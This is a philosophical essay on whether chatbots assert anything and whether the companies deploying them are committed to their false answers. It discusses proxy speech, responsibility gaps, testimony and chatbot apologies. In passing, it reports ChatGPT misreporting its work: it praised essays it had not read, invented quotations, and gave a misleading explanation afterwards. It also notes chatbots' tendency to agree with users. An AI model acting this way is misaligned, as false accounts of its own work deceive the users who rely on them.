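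The two cases also differ in how anyone could answer a challenge to the claim. If a reader asks how Google knows that a clinic's line is open at night, Google can refer the reader to the clinic, which can give a reason or correct its page. If a chatbot makes the same claim from its parameters alone, there is no author to refer the reader to. The model can generate a justification, but it does so in the same way that it generated the claim.

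Many systems now attach links to generated sentences. Schlangen objects that a generated attribution is just as unreliable as the claim it supports. This seems too strong where the link works, because the reader can open the page and check. Still, a link doesn't make the page's author answerable for a summary that someone else's software wrote. Google's AI Overviews, which are generated summaries with links, combine features of both cases. A later section discusses a Munich court's ruling on them.

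### If assertion depends on intention

Many philosophers reject the idea that speech acts consist of commitments. Harris defends *intentionalism*, the view that to assert something is to intend one's audience to believe it, partly by getting them to recognize that intention. Communication succeeds when the audience works out what the speaker was trying to do. On a closely related view, an assertion expresses the speaker's belief.

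Harris argues that Geurts's theory has trouble with misunderstandings. A speaker may merely predict what he will do while his listener thinks he is promising to do it. Explaining what went wrong seems to require mentioning what the speaker meant. Harris also imagines two people who come to share the same false memory of what one of them said. In Geurts's theory the original commitment could still exist, but it would not influence what either of them did, because both would act on the false memory. This second objection is less troubling for written text, since either person could look up the original message and hold the other to it.

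If intentionalism is right, a machine can assert something only if it has intentions of the required kind. Bender thinks a chatbot built on a language model has no such intentions about the content of its sentences. The electricity supplier can't easily provide the missing intention either. Nobody there knew the chatbot would write that cancelling is free, so nobody there intended the customer to believe it. On this view, the customer read a false sentence that no one had asserted.

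The commitment view doesn't by itself imply that a chatbot is a speaker. Schlangen relies on that view but argues that a commitment must have possible consequences for whoever breaks it, and he concludes that chatbots don't assert anything. He names other philosophers who disagree, and the next section covers their dispute.

Harris accepts that assertions create commitments but explains them differently. On his account, people who exchange information share the aim of increasing what at least one of them knows. A speaker who asserts something she doesn't believe works against that aim, and the listener may criticize her for it. If she only pretended to share the aim, she has done something else wrong by deceiving the listener about what they were doing together.

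Harris doesn't discuss machines, but under his explanation, the supplier's customer could have a complaint even if nobody asserted anything. A company that puts a chat window on its website and invites questions about fees leads customers to think that it is trying to inform them. If it made no serious effort to get the answers right, it has misled them about what it was trying to do.

This complaint is about the company's conduct in offering the chatbot, so it would fail if the company had taken every reasonable care and the chatbot still got the fee wrong. But if the company is publicly committed to what its chatbot wrote, the customer can hold the company to the free cancellation, however careful it was.

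## The argument that the provider is committed, and whether the machine could be instead

One argument that the electricity supplier is committed to its chatbot's answer runs as follows:

1. Readers take a chatbot's output as assertion, meaning that they take someone to be telling them that something is true.
2. An assertion commits someone to what it states.
3. The machine can't bear this commitment.
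4. Neither the user nor the people who wrote the training text bear it.
5. The provider offers the output to the public and can correct it.
6. So the provider is committed to the output.

This is a reconstruction, since Bender states the first three premises but doesn't assemble the argument in this way. The premise about readers comes from the 2021 paper. The premise about assertion rests on the idea of public commitment. In her 2024 lecture, Bender added that someone whose commitments turn out to be false is either lying or misinformed. In *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender* (2023), she told two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives that computer programs "are not the kind of thing that can take responsibility". She cites Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, for this point.

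She doesn't state the premise about users and authors. The premise about providers is closest to her view that Google committed itself by displaying an answer. On chatbots, she mostly asks questions in her lecture, such as who is accountable for a machine's utterances and when an organization should be comfortable with text generated "in its name".

### What the premises leave out

People can mistake something for an assertion. Suppose a woman walking through a park hears an actor rehearse the line "The bridge is out" and turns back. The actor hasn't told her anything about a bridge. Commitment depends partly on how people treat one another, but the actor could fairly reply that she had misunderstood. The argument therefore works only if readers are reasonable in taking the output as assertion, which depends largely on how the provider presents it.

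The argument applies only when a provider offers its system's output as information. Bender's testimony compares ChatGPT, for a different purpose, to the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives answers such as "Signs point to yes". The toy's maker offers these answers to the public and could change them. It even chose every one of them in advance, which no chatbot provider does. Yet nobody would hold the maker to "Signs point to yes", because it sells the answers as a game. The electricity supplier, by contrast, invites customers to ask about their fees, and so offers the answers as information.

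Being able to correct a statement is a weak reason to think someone is committed to it. A man who overhears his neighbor giving a tourist wrong directions could correct the mistake, and perhaps he should, but he hasn't claimed anything himself.

Ruling out the machine, the user and the people who wrote the training text doesn't show that the provider is committed either, because perhaps nobody is. A *responsibility gap* is a case where people look for someone to hold responsible and no one meets the usual conditions. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that chatbots create a new gap of this kind, in the duties that speakers owe one another.

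### Whether providers are committed or ought to be

Bender testified to Congress in October 2023 that ChatGPT's output "comes without any commitment to its contents" and that at present "no one is actually accountable" for the synthetic media entering circulation. She asked for rules that would always make clear which person, corporation or other organization is accountable for any harm the output causes.

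These statements are consistent if Bender was first describing how things were and then saying how they should be. On this reading, Bender would reject the reconstructed argument's conclusion as a description of 2023 but might accept it as a demand.

Both claims could also be true if providers are already committed to their chatbots' answers but nobody enforces that commitment. Similarly, a landlord who wrongly keeps a deposit owes it to the tenant even if no court ever makes him pay. "No one is actually accountable" would then mean that nobody holds providers to account in practice. Bender's treatment of Google fits this reading better, since she described the company as committing itself to its answers without any new law.

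It matters to the supplier's customer whether the supplier is already committed or only ought to be. If it is already committed, she has a complaint about the answer she received last week; otherwise she has a reason to support a new rule, which may come too late to help with her bill. The two claims also need different evidence. Evidence that providers are committed would come from what they invite people to rely on and how people respond when an answer turns out to be false. The provider's ability to correct the output, and the money it makes from it, are better reasons for thinking that it ought to be committed.

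Bender's request to Congress also concerned harm, which is different from commitment. A ladder maker can be accountable for an injury from a broken rung without having told anyone anything. Congress could satisfy her request by making providers pay for harm in the same way, without treating anyone as having said what a chatbot wrote. Such a rule wouldn't cover a false answer that harmed no one.

### The case that chatbots assert

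Philosophers have debated the premise about the machine more than any other. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions themselves.

One reason to think that a chatbot could itself be committed to what it says is that informing people is arguably part of its function. A model trained only to predict the next word may have no function beyond producing likely text, but developers adjust later models to give correct answers, and people use them because the answers are right often enough. Chatbots also seem to use words for different purposes at different times. People worry about a false answer to a factual question but not about a false sentence in a short story they asked for, which suggests that they take only the answer as a claim about the world. Finally, chatbots behave much as people do after asserting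 something. They can usually give reasons for a claim, avoid contradicting it in the next line, and withdraw it when a user shows that it is wrong.

In a forthcoming book discussed in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026), Cappelen and Dever call ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that can make assertions and hold beliefs. Stone and Stojnić object that the book doesn't explain what ChatGPT's intentions to communicate would consist of.

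### Four objections

Williams and Bayne also set out four objections. The first is that an asserter has to understand its own sentences, and a system trained only on text may know which words go with "red" without knowing what red looks like. They reply that blind people also have a partial grasp of "red", and that most leading chatbots process images and sound as well as text.

The second objection is that only something capable of beliefs and intentions can make assertions. In *Conversations with Chatbots*, Connolly finds nothing in a chatbot's design that justifies attributing either to it, although he grants that chatbots do many language tasks nearly as well as humans. There is some evidence, however, that language models have internal states that resemble beliefs. Williams and Bayne describe an experiment by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns in the internal activity of two Llama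 models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along these patterns made the models treat false statements as true, and vice versa.

The third objection concerns *mentalising*, the ability to track what other people think. Intentionalism, which goes back to Paul Grice, requires this ability because the speaker has to intend the hearer to recognize the speaker's intention. Early tests suggested that language models were good at reasoning about other minds, but more detailed studies found the ability brittle. Williams and Bayne note that Grice's requirements may be too demanding even for human adults, who often rely on cruder methods in conversation.

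The fourth objection, about norms, bears most directly on commitment. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an asserter must produce output whose function is to describe the world, and that the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. Models trained for correctness may meet the requirement about describing, they argue, but nobody can sanction them. The sanction in question is a loss of credibility, and it works only under three conditions:

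- People keep track of how credible the speaker is.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

People can keep track of which chatbots are reliable, and alignment training arguably makes a model sensitive to human judgments of its credibility. Butlin and Viebahn think that current chatbots fail the last condition because they have no interests that a bad reputation could damage. They illustrate this with an imaginary thermometer that has a button for people to press after an inaccurate reading. After a certain number of presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to people's opinion of its accuracy, but it would be strange to say that they had sanctioned it, or that it had asserted anything about the temperature. Retraining a chatbot after complaints looks much the same.

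A company that runs a chatbot meets these conditions far more easily. Customers compare providers, and a provider watches its ratings and loses business if it gets a reputation for false answers. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that having interests probably requires being conscious or caring about something, and a company might do that only through its people. Even so, the provider has something to lose, so their reason for excluding the machine is also a reason to look to the provider.

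### Partial assertion

Williams and Bayne propose a compromise. If a toddler answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today, it isn't clear whether she has asserted that she went there. She has some of the abilities that assertion requires, and only to some degree. Williams and Bayne call what she does *proto-assertion* and think that chatbots do it too, though with a different mix of abilities. Their account can exclude the thermometer, which can't explain or defend its readings.

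This seems a sensible description of what chatbots do, but it doesn't help the customer much. Marsili distinguishes the duty to defend a claim or take it back from the duty to be accountable for it. A chatbot can partly fulfil the first, since it can produce a reason or a correction on request. It can't be accountable in the way the supplier can, because if a fee appears on the bill, the chatbot has no money to refund and loses nothing when the customer blames it.

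A chatbot can apologize for an error and then make another. Stone and Stojnić describe a conversation from 2025 in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised essays that it hadn't retrieved and quoted lines that weren't in them. When she objected, it generated an apology that promised a "full, honest response", then an explanation that wrongly implied it had read some of the other essays. A person who apologized like this would lose credibility with Guinzburg and so have a reason to be more careful, but if anyone had such a reason here, it was OpenAI.

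### Make-believe, meaning and respect

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that chatbots' output is literally meaningless, and that users treat it as meaningful by playing a game of make-believe in which a fictional character is speaking. His main example is Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months and still asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Weizenbaum concluded that the program could cause delusions in normal people. Mallory thinks the secretary was no more deluded than someone who cries when a character dies in a play.

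People can learn about the real world through make-believe. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot is pretending that Italy is a boot, but a listener still learns where Crotone is. Similarly, a user who pretends that Siri "says" a film starts at eight can learn when it starts. Mallory means the theory to cover only the systems that existed when he wrote, and he accepts that some users really are deluded.

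If Mallory is right, most readers don't take the output as assertion, and the argument fails at its first premise. The provider might still have to answer for errors. Mallory compares chatbots to calculators and scientific instruments, and someone who relies on a calculator can complain to its maker if the sums are wrong. The supplier's customer may only be pretending that somebody in the chat window is talking to her, but she really wants to know the fee. She could complain that the supplier gave her a faulty instrument. That could justify compensation, but it wouldn't mean the supplier had asserted that cancelling is free.

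Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism treats a chatbot as merely a more convincing prop than a calculator, when chatbots are actually closer to human speakers. Stone and Stojnić reject the claim that a chatbot's output is meaningless, arguing that words get their meaning from the conventions and history of a language and that a speaker's intentions aren't needed. They imagine a doctor who accidentally sends a nurse a text meant for his child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the nurse then tests a patient at four, she can say that she followed the doctor's instructions, and it would be bizarre to tell her that the message had no meaning.

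Stone and Stojnić deliberately leave open whether a chatbot itself asserts anything. But if they are right, the chatbot's sentence about the fee has a definite content that someone could be committed to. The doctor's case also suggests that people can hold someone to words he never meant for them, although the doctor wrote the message himself.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues on moral grounds that present models can't assert. Asserting something means giving one's word, which requires being able to cooperate with the listener. Cooperating requires what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to take proper account of what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. People who receive this respect in a joint activity owe it in return. Almotahari holds that nobody owes it to present language models, and concludes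 that the models can't be showing it to us. Anyone who suspects that people do owe chatbots some respect will reject that premise.

Other philosophers ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes it over the same loudspeaker. Almotahari answers that a computer passes on knowledge in a fundamentally different way, because human assertion depends on cooperation. That may be so, but passengers who miss a flight because the announcement gave the wrong gate will complain to the airport or the airline in either case, and their complaint doesn't depend on whether the computer asserted anything.

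### Whether more capable models change the answer

Better models have weakened the objection about understanding more than the others. Williams and Bayne argued in 2024 that grasping mathematical concepts depends mainly on knowing what follows from what, and needs little contact with the physical world. Models have since proved previously unproven theorems, so it is hard to argue that they have no grasp of mathematics.

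The case for attributing intentions to the system has gained less. Stone and Stojnić conclude that adding instructions, retrieved documents and step-by-step reasoning to a model makes it harder to attribute intentions to the resulting system. These additions may constrain the output and make it more coherent. But the system still selects its final wording by a learned measure of which replies people prefer, and this measure isn't guaranteed to consistently favor getting a particular message across.

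Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether models understand what an assertion requires of a speaker. They used a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since people are often unaware of the rain, but nobody can sensibly assert it. Asserting that it is raining presents the speaker as believing it. The researchers made 200 sentences of this kind, presented them as the words of a woman called Robin, and asked 12 models whether what she said made sense.

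Most of the models ranked the sentences as people do, below ordinary sentences and above outright contradictions. They also responded to the difference between asserting and reading aloud. In one version, Robin reads "The side gate is closed" from a school worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it, which is sensible. Changing the setting to reading aloud raised the share of "yes" answers by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't. The same change raised the share for ordinary sentences by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

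The researchers then asked each model what it would say in Robin's position and, separately, what position Robin must be in if she said a given sentence. The answers didn't match. When Robin had evidence that the gate was closed but believed it was open, the models answered that they would say only that it wasn't closed. But when given the sentence "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that," they answered that Robin might be in this same position. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models seem to apply a learned rule about such sentences without working out what a speaker would have to believe.

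This is some evidence that models don't grasp the norms of assertion the way people do. It isn't strong evidence about the best models, because eleven of the twelve were open models and the other was one of Anthropic's smaller ones. Even passing every part of the test wouldn't commit a model to anything, because it's possible to know the rules of a practice without taking part in it.

The objection about sanctions is therefore the hardest to answer by making models more capable. A model can give better answers and still have nothing to lose when one is wrong. It might have something to lose if it had lasting interests of its own, and perhaps money or a reputation that it cared about. Whether future systems will have such things depends on how people build and treat them as well as on how capable they are.

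### Employees assert, and their employers still answer

Even if the philosophers most favorable to chatbots are right and the supplier's chatbot did assert that cancelling is free, the supplier would still be committed to that claim. When a human employee tells a customer the same thing, both she and her company are committed to it. So the argument doesn't need the premise that the machine can't bear a commitment, except to show that the provider is the only party committed.

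Whether the chatbot itself could be committed matters even less when the statement concerns the company's own conduct. *Empty Commitments* (2026) points out that researchers on software agents have long separated what an agent can commit itself to from what it can commit others to. A chatbot can't waive a cancellation fee, so if "cancelling is free" commits anyone to charging nothing, it has to be the company, whatever abilities the chatbot has. An answer about the capital of Spain is different, since no particular company has to do anything to make it true.

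The provider would have a better defense if the chatbot were speaking for itself. A newspaper that prints a reader's letter isn't committed to everything in it, and a provider might say that it likewise only gives a platform to an independent speaker. But the reader signed the letter, can reply to critics, and stands to lose some credibility if it is wrong. A provider couldn't fairly shift its commitment to a machine that had nothing to lose, because the customer would then have nobody to hold to the answer.

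### The user and the authors of the training text

The people who wrote the training text are usually easy to rule out. None of them wrote about this customer's contract, and a generated sentence usually draws on patterns from many authors. Even if the model has memorised a 2019 blog post saying that the supplier charges nothing for cancelling, the blogger is committed only to what she said then, and she didn't offer it as an answer to a customer in 2026.

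The user is harder to rule out, because people often publish generated text as their own. On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender recalled that before testifying at a congressional hearing, she watched an earlier one. The opening statement surprised her so much that she kept checking whether the speaker was really a Republican. The speaker then admitted that ChatGPT or a similar system had written it. Bender found it odd that people would use synthetic text in place of their own words in a setting where it could have an impact.

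Politicians have always read out speeches that other people wrote, and listeners hold the politician to them, not the speechwriter. The same applies when a chatbot wrote the speech. This speaker's admission, however, made her statement more like Robin's worksheet, something read aloud by a person who does not necessarily stand behind it. Until then, listeners had every reason to take the statement as hers, and if she had never made the admission, she would have been committed to the whole speech.

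*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an online essay, seems to disagree. It argues that a sentence from a language model "is said by no one" and that, even if models have minds, generated text isn't the testimony of the person who posts it. Testimony in this sense shows how someone thinks and is open to follow-up questions, and a person who hasn't thought through a claim can't offer that. But the essay also says that people who post generated text can't excuse its errors afterwards by saying a machine wrote it. These positions are consistent if commitment doesn't depend on belief, because someone who posts a machine's claims as her own may then have to answer for them even if they reveal nothing about her thinking.

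The premise that the user doesn't bear the commitment is therefore false whenever a user adopts the text. This doesn't necessarily release the provider, because a commitment is owed to particular people. Suppose a job applicant asks a chatbot to describe a company's history for her cover letter, and it gets the founding date wrong. The applicant's commitment to the date is owed to the employer who reads the letter. The employer has no complaint against the chatbot's provider and may not know a chatbot was involved. But the applicant relied on the chatbot's answer, so if the provider is committed to its chatbot's answers at all, it owes that commitment to her.

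Fiction is a simpler case because nobody presents it as true. If a user asks for a story in which cancelling an electricity contract is free, neither the user nor the provider is committed to the claim that it is free. The user knows this, but someone who later finds the passage without its context might not. Whoever posted it without explanation would then be to blame for the misunderstanding.

When a user dictates the content, the provider's part is smaller still. A chatbot that corrects the grammar of a letter accusing a landlord of theft is working like a secretary, and nobody thinks a secretary who types an accusation has made it. Many cases fall between dictation and a genuine question. A customer might write "I heard cancelling is free, is that right?" and the chatbot might answer "yes". She asked whether the claim was true, so the "yes" commits whoever is answering, as it did in the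 umbrella conversation, even though the claim came from her and chatbots tend to agree with what users seem to believe.

Dictation also excuses a provider only to people who know the words were dictated. When Tay repeated what Twitter users wrote to it, those users could hardly complain that Microsoft had told them anything. Other readers might have seen only an abusive post from a Microsoft-run account, with no sign that a stranger had supplied the words.

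## Whether a company can speak through a machine whose sentences it does not choose

Nobody at Microsoft chose the words of Tay's posts, and nobody at the electricity supplier chose the words "cancelling is free". The supplier offers its chatbot to the public and can correct it, but this doesn't explain how the chatbot's sentence could be the supplier's own statement. It might be *proxy speech*, which is speech by one party that counts as another's, as when a spokesperson answers questions for a minister.

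### A child buying flour

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, first applied this idea to machines, using programs such as route planners. Google Maps could produce directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, with more than a hundred steps, that perhaps no human had considered. Nickel concludes that such a program originates the content of its output, unlike a thermometer, whose designer knows exactly what it will show at any given temperature. But he thinks it absurd to hold a computer to a promise or an assertion, so responsibility must lie with persons or companies, "or with nobody at all".

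In one example, Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour. He doesn't know the price or the brands, so he leaves those details to her. Lisa has to be able to say what is needed to buy flour, but she doesn't need an adult's general competence. If anyone asks why she bought whole wheat flour, Bart is the one who has to answer. Similarly, a chatbot could supply the words while a company makes them count as a claim or a promise.

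Nickel holds Bart responsible only "so long as Lisa did her job adequately", and the supplier's chatbot did its job badly. If Lisa came home with cat food, Bart could fairly say that he hadn't asked for it, though he would still have to sort things out with the shop.

Nickel also imagines an airline whose ticketing system keeps selling at the old price after a recent price rise. The airline might claim that these sales aren't binding because they didn't reflect its intentions. He warns that companies could use proxies in this way to "muddy the waters", and he expects legal and institutional norms to settle part of the question, which courts have begun to do. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that a German court rejected the defense that a medical practice's chatbot was a third party, in line with a 2024 Canadian decision. The next section covers such rulings.

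### Fines that a machine sends out

*What Might Machines Mean?* (Green and Michel, 2022) begins with the example of a tax official. If a state taxes income at 6% and someone earns $50,000, the state is already committed to demanding $3,000. An official who writes to demand the money puts that commitment into words. She doesn't need the complicated intentions that Grice required of a speaker, as long as the state has authorized her and she stays within its commitments.

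Green and Michel then replace the official with machines. In one example, a town's traffic system automatically sends a demand for 50 euros to a driver who did 100 km/h in an 80 km/h zone. In another, an imaginary police robot stops drivers, asks why they were speeding, and chooses between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. Green and Michel argue that the robot's statements are speech acts on behalf of the police department if they fall within the department's commitments. Williams and Bayne describe the department as having adopted a "blanket endorsement" of the system's output, in effect approving every fine in advance.

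The condition about existing commitments works well for correct answers but not for mistakes. If the supplier's contracts set a cancellation fee of $60, the supplier was not already committed to "cancelling is free." Green and Michel offer the condition as sufficient but not necessary, so their account leaves open whether the supplier is committed to such a mistake, which is the case that matters most to the customer.

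Another idea in their paper is more helpful here. Someone who said in October 2020 that Joe Biden would tackle the pandemic if he won had not asserted that he would tackle it, but she became committed to that claim once he won. A company could similarly commit itself to whatever its chatbot tells customers about fees, either explicitly or by how it presents the chat window. When the chatbot then writes "cancelling is free", the company is committed to free cancellation. A raffle organizer owes the prize to whoever holds the winning ticket in much the same way, although nobody chose the number and the drum that produced it has no beliefs.

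This seems the most promising version of the proxy account, because it can apply even when the company didn't choose the sentence and the machine didn't understand it. The company must still have given the general assurance, and a customer can judge whether it has from what the company says and does.

### Spokespersons and groups

Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* bases its account on human spokespersons, such as Kevin Lewis, who in 2017 denied on Barack Obama's behalf that Obama had ordered surveillance of any US citizen. A spokesperson's words commit the *principal*, the person or group she speaks for, much as if the principal had said them, even if the principal is asleep at the time. This requires the principal to authorize the spokesperson, and the audience to understand the arrangement and know whom the principal has chosen. The spokesperson doesn't have to believe what she says.

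Ludwig argues that a company can assert something even if it has no beliefs of its own. His example is a chess club that will meet in the library on Fridays if the location is central, the time is convenient and the facilities are adequate. A different third of the members rejects each condition, so each passes by two to one. The club then announces that the library meets all three, although no member thinks so. Ludwig counts the announcement as sincere because the members are jointly committed to acting on it. It follows that the supplier could be committed to free cancellation even though nobody who works there believed that cancellation was free.

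But the club voted, and nobody at the supplier ever adopted free cancellation. On Ludwig's account, a principal can disavow statements that go beyond a spokesperson's authority or clearly contradict the instructions she was given, and is committed only to the gist when she chooses her own words. People didn't take the Trump administration to be committed to its spokesman Sean Spicer's remark that Hitler "didn't even sink to using chemical weapons". The supplier can't dismiss "free" as a detail of wording, since it was the whole answer, but it could point out that the answer contradicted the price list it had given the chatbot.

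If a company could avoid commitment by claiming that it authorized only true statements, no false statement by an employee or a chatbot would ever commit it to anything. It makes more sense to define a proxy's authority by subject. A chatbot that the supplier sets up to answer questions about fees speaks for it about fees, whether the answers are right or wrong, but not about unrelated subjects. Ludwig's requirement that the audience understand the arrangement supports this, because customers can see what a chat window is for but can't see the chatbot's instructions. There would still be exceptions, such as an offer to sell the whole company for a dollar, which no sensible customer would think the supplier had authorized.

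### Objections about the principal and the proxy

Lisa clearly speaks for Bart. Williams and Bayne object that a general chatbot usually speaks for no one so obvious, because an algorithm generates its answers with no direct human involvement. They think Green and Michel's model covers only the narrow cases in which an organization deploys a system to write on its behalf.

The lack of human involvement can't be the whole problem, since Bart wasn't in the shop. A bigger difficulty is that a general chatbot often has no position to represent. The supplier has a policy on cancellation, but OpenAI has no official view on when a medieval battle took place. An encyclopedia's publisher may not have one either, but readers still rightly complain to it about a wrong date, because it sells the articles as reliable and its editors approved them. The provider of a general chatbot also offers answers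 for people to use, but nobody approves each one, so the provider is a weaker candidate for a principal than the publisher or the supplier.

Williams and Bayne also discuss Butlin and Viebahn's argument that there are two kinds of proxy and that chatbots fit neither well. The first kind reads out a script and only conveys the principal's assertion. The second is free to interpret the principal and makes her own assertions about what the principal believes. She therefore needs the understanding and attitudes that assertion requires, and other people must be able to sanction her if she gets the principal wrong. A chatbot does more than read out a script, but treating it as an interpreter raises every objection to machine assertion again.

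This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use proxy speech to show that chatbots make assertions, but it is less serious for the customer's complaint. If the supplier has given a general assurance about the chatbot's answers, it can be committed to them even if the chatbot understands no more than the raffle drum does. However, "proxy" then describes the chatbot somewhat loosely, because the supplier is committed by its own assurance and not by an act of speaking by the machine.

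### The film, the oven and the missing order

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Guido Löhr accepts the proxy account for simple voice assistants but not for more advanced chatbots. He argues that a company can be responsible for a chatbot as a product without being responsible for each of its sentences. A statement or promise creates duties to a particular person, and he thinks that when a chatbot makes one, there may be nobody who has those duties.

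His examples involve "Alexa 2.0", an imaginary assistant that keeps learning in its owner's home. According to its manual, the assistant will make mistakes at first and may need a year to adapt, after which a dissatisfied owner can return it.

- **The film.** Alexa tells its owner that a film starts at 8 pm. That turns out to be the time in Hong Kong, and the owner is in Amsterdam. Alexa apologizes and promises to be more careful.
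- **The oven.** The owner tells Alexa to turn on the oven at exactly 6 pm and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect and say that the device is still learning.
- **The order.** Alexa promises to buy a new Amazon product when it becomes available, then doesn't. Amazon can check whether the program works properly but can't find out why it failed this time.

Löhr argues that it would be a mistake to blame Amazon in any of these cases. But he does hold Amazon responsible for racist output, for mistakes that continue after months of learning, and for delivering socks when the customer ordered chocolate.

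The socks case is hard to reconcile with the missing order, since in both a customer asked Amazon's device for one of Amazon's goods and didn't get it. A shop that loses an order still has to deal with the customer, even if it never finds out how the order was lost. The oven case is mainly about a timer that didn't work, whatever the assistant said about it. The film is Löhr's best example, because Amazon doesn't run the cinema and a letter of complaint about one wrong showtime would seem excessive. But the letter may seem excessive only because so little was at stake. It would seem reasonable if the assistant had wrongly told its owner that a medicine was safe to take with alcohol.

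It also doesn't matter much that the duties are owed to a particular person, because companies often have such duties. For example, the supplier owes a correct bill to this customer, not to her neighbor.

Löhr concludes that people must either extend the idea of responsibility to chatbots, which he prefers, or admit that they have no language for what chatbots do. The second option isn't as bad as he suggests. Stone and Stojnić point out that AI researchers who test whether a model is "honest" assume that its sentences can be true or false. One can therefore say that Alexa gave a false time for the film without deciding whether Alexa asserted anything.

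### Whether lack of control is an excuse

Löhr's argument depends on the principle that people aren't to blame for what they could neither control nor foresee, provided they weren't negligent. He takes it from Andreas Matthias, who described responsibility gaps in 2004 with the example of an elevator that learns from a building's traffic. The elevator leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias argued that the manufacturer wasn't responsible for the delay because it couldn't have predicted it, since the elevator had changed its own program after installation.

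A company that releases a chatbot usually can't predict a particular mistake, but it can often predict how many there will be. Suppose that the supplier's chatbot answers 100,000 questions a month and gets 1% of them wrong. If the errors are independent, the expected number is 1,000, with a standard deviation of

√(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 31.

In about 95% of months, between 940 and 1,060 customers will get a wrong answer. The supplier can't predict which ones, but it knew when it launched the chatbot that there would be about a thousand a month. It may have had good reasons to go ahead, especially if its human staff make more mistakes, but it can't claim that it didn't expect these errors.

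A good excuse doesn't cancel a commitment. An employee who reads the wrong fee from a misprinted price list isn't to blame, but she still has to take back what she said when the customer challenges it. Löhr himself writes that if you wrongly tell a friend that the sun is shining, your friend "is owed an apology or an excuse". If the speaker owes the excuse, then having one doesn't show that there was no speaker.

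Löhr's examples also depend on a device that changes after the company sells it. The supplier's chatbot runs on a model whose parameters the developer fixed before release, so the companies can test and replace it. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz note in *Chatbot apologies* that many chatbots keep nothing from one chat to the next. Others store notes about a user, but the developer still controls the model that uses those notes. Löhr's argument is stronger for a system that retrains itself in someone's home, though the company chose to sell a device that works that way.

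A company also has more control once it learns of a mistake. Ludwig suggests that a principal who knows what a spokesperson has said, and has had a chance to disavow it, may count as endorsing it by staying silent. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a similar legal argument by Eugene Volokh, that people who learn that their own posts are defamatory and leave them up can be liable for publishing them. A reply in a private chat leaves nothing to take down, so the closest equivalent is to keep running a chatbot that the company knows is giving the same false answer. But the company has to find out first, and a customer who types "that was wrong" into the chat window may not have told any human being.

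*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes the complaint in the Garcia lawsuit, which treats Character.AI as responsible for its chatbots' words even though the company doesn't precisely control them.

### The testimony gap

If nobody takes responsibility for a chatbot's answer, it is also unclear why anyone should believe it. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, use Brandom's account of assertion to argue that testimony requires someone who can answer for it. A machine can't, so unless a human vouches for its output, the output by itself gives no reason for belief. Sparrow and Flenady think people overlook this because someone has usually vouched for a machine before they rely on it.

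AI output has been compared to Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, just as she could from a light sensor. But the squawk is only a sign of something red, whereas a person who says "That is red" makes a claim that she can be asked to defend and that others can use as a premise.

A chatbot's output can be evidence even if no one has vouched for it. If a customer has checked forty of the chatbot's answers against her bills and all of them were right, she has good reason to trust the next one. Sparrow and Flenady allow for this reasoning but say that the responsibility for it is then hers. Unless the supplier has vouched for the answer, she has no one to refer people to if they challenge it.

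Sparrow and Flenady don't require the person who vouches for a machine to understand everything that happens inside it. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgment has watched the machine be reliable over time. They also warn that it can be unjust to hold people to claims they never stood behind or had no means of checking. A nurse would have this complaint if her hospital told her to sign off on diagnoses from a system she couldn't check. The supplier would not have the same complaint, because it sets the fee and can check the chatbot's answers against its own price list.

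They believe that vouching can only cover the testimony gap, not close it, because a community may always discover that it was wrong to trust a machine. That is true, but people also discover that they were wrong to trust human experts.

### What a chatbot's apology is worth

Alexa apologizes when it gives the wrong time for the film, and real chatbots also apologize for their mistakes. Magnus and colleagues began a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by claiming that an earlier wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that" and wanted to "help make things right", though it had no record of the answer and no way to pay them.

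Magnus and colleagues compare chatbots' apologies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a *categorical apology*, the most serious kind. Its twelve features include getting the facts right, accepting blame one deserves, feeling regret, and committing to reform and redress. The rote apology, such as a bank's recorded message to callers on hold, is at the other extreme. Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot's apology is at most rote, however well it fits the occasion. Chatbots tend to apologize whenever a user complains, whether or not anything went wrong, and a chatbot that retains nothing from the conversation can't keep a promise to do better.

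A user can learn facts through make-believe, as with Siri and the film, but learns nothing about the world by pretending that a chatbot is sorry. Magnus and colleagues make an exception for a chatbot that apologized more profusely for worse mistakes and declined to apologize when it had made none, because its apologies would at least carry information.

Users don't seem to think that chatbots accept blame. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study by several of the same researchers, participants rated chatbots only 2.53 on average for control over and responsibility for their own actions. Participants still preferred apologies that explained the error or expressed empathy, but they may simply prefer useful and polite replies.

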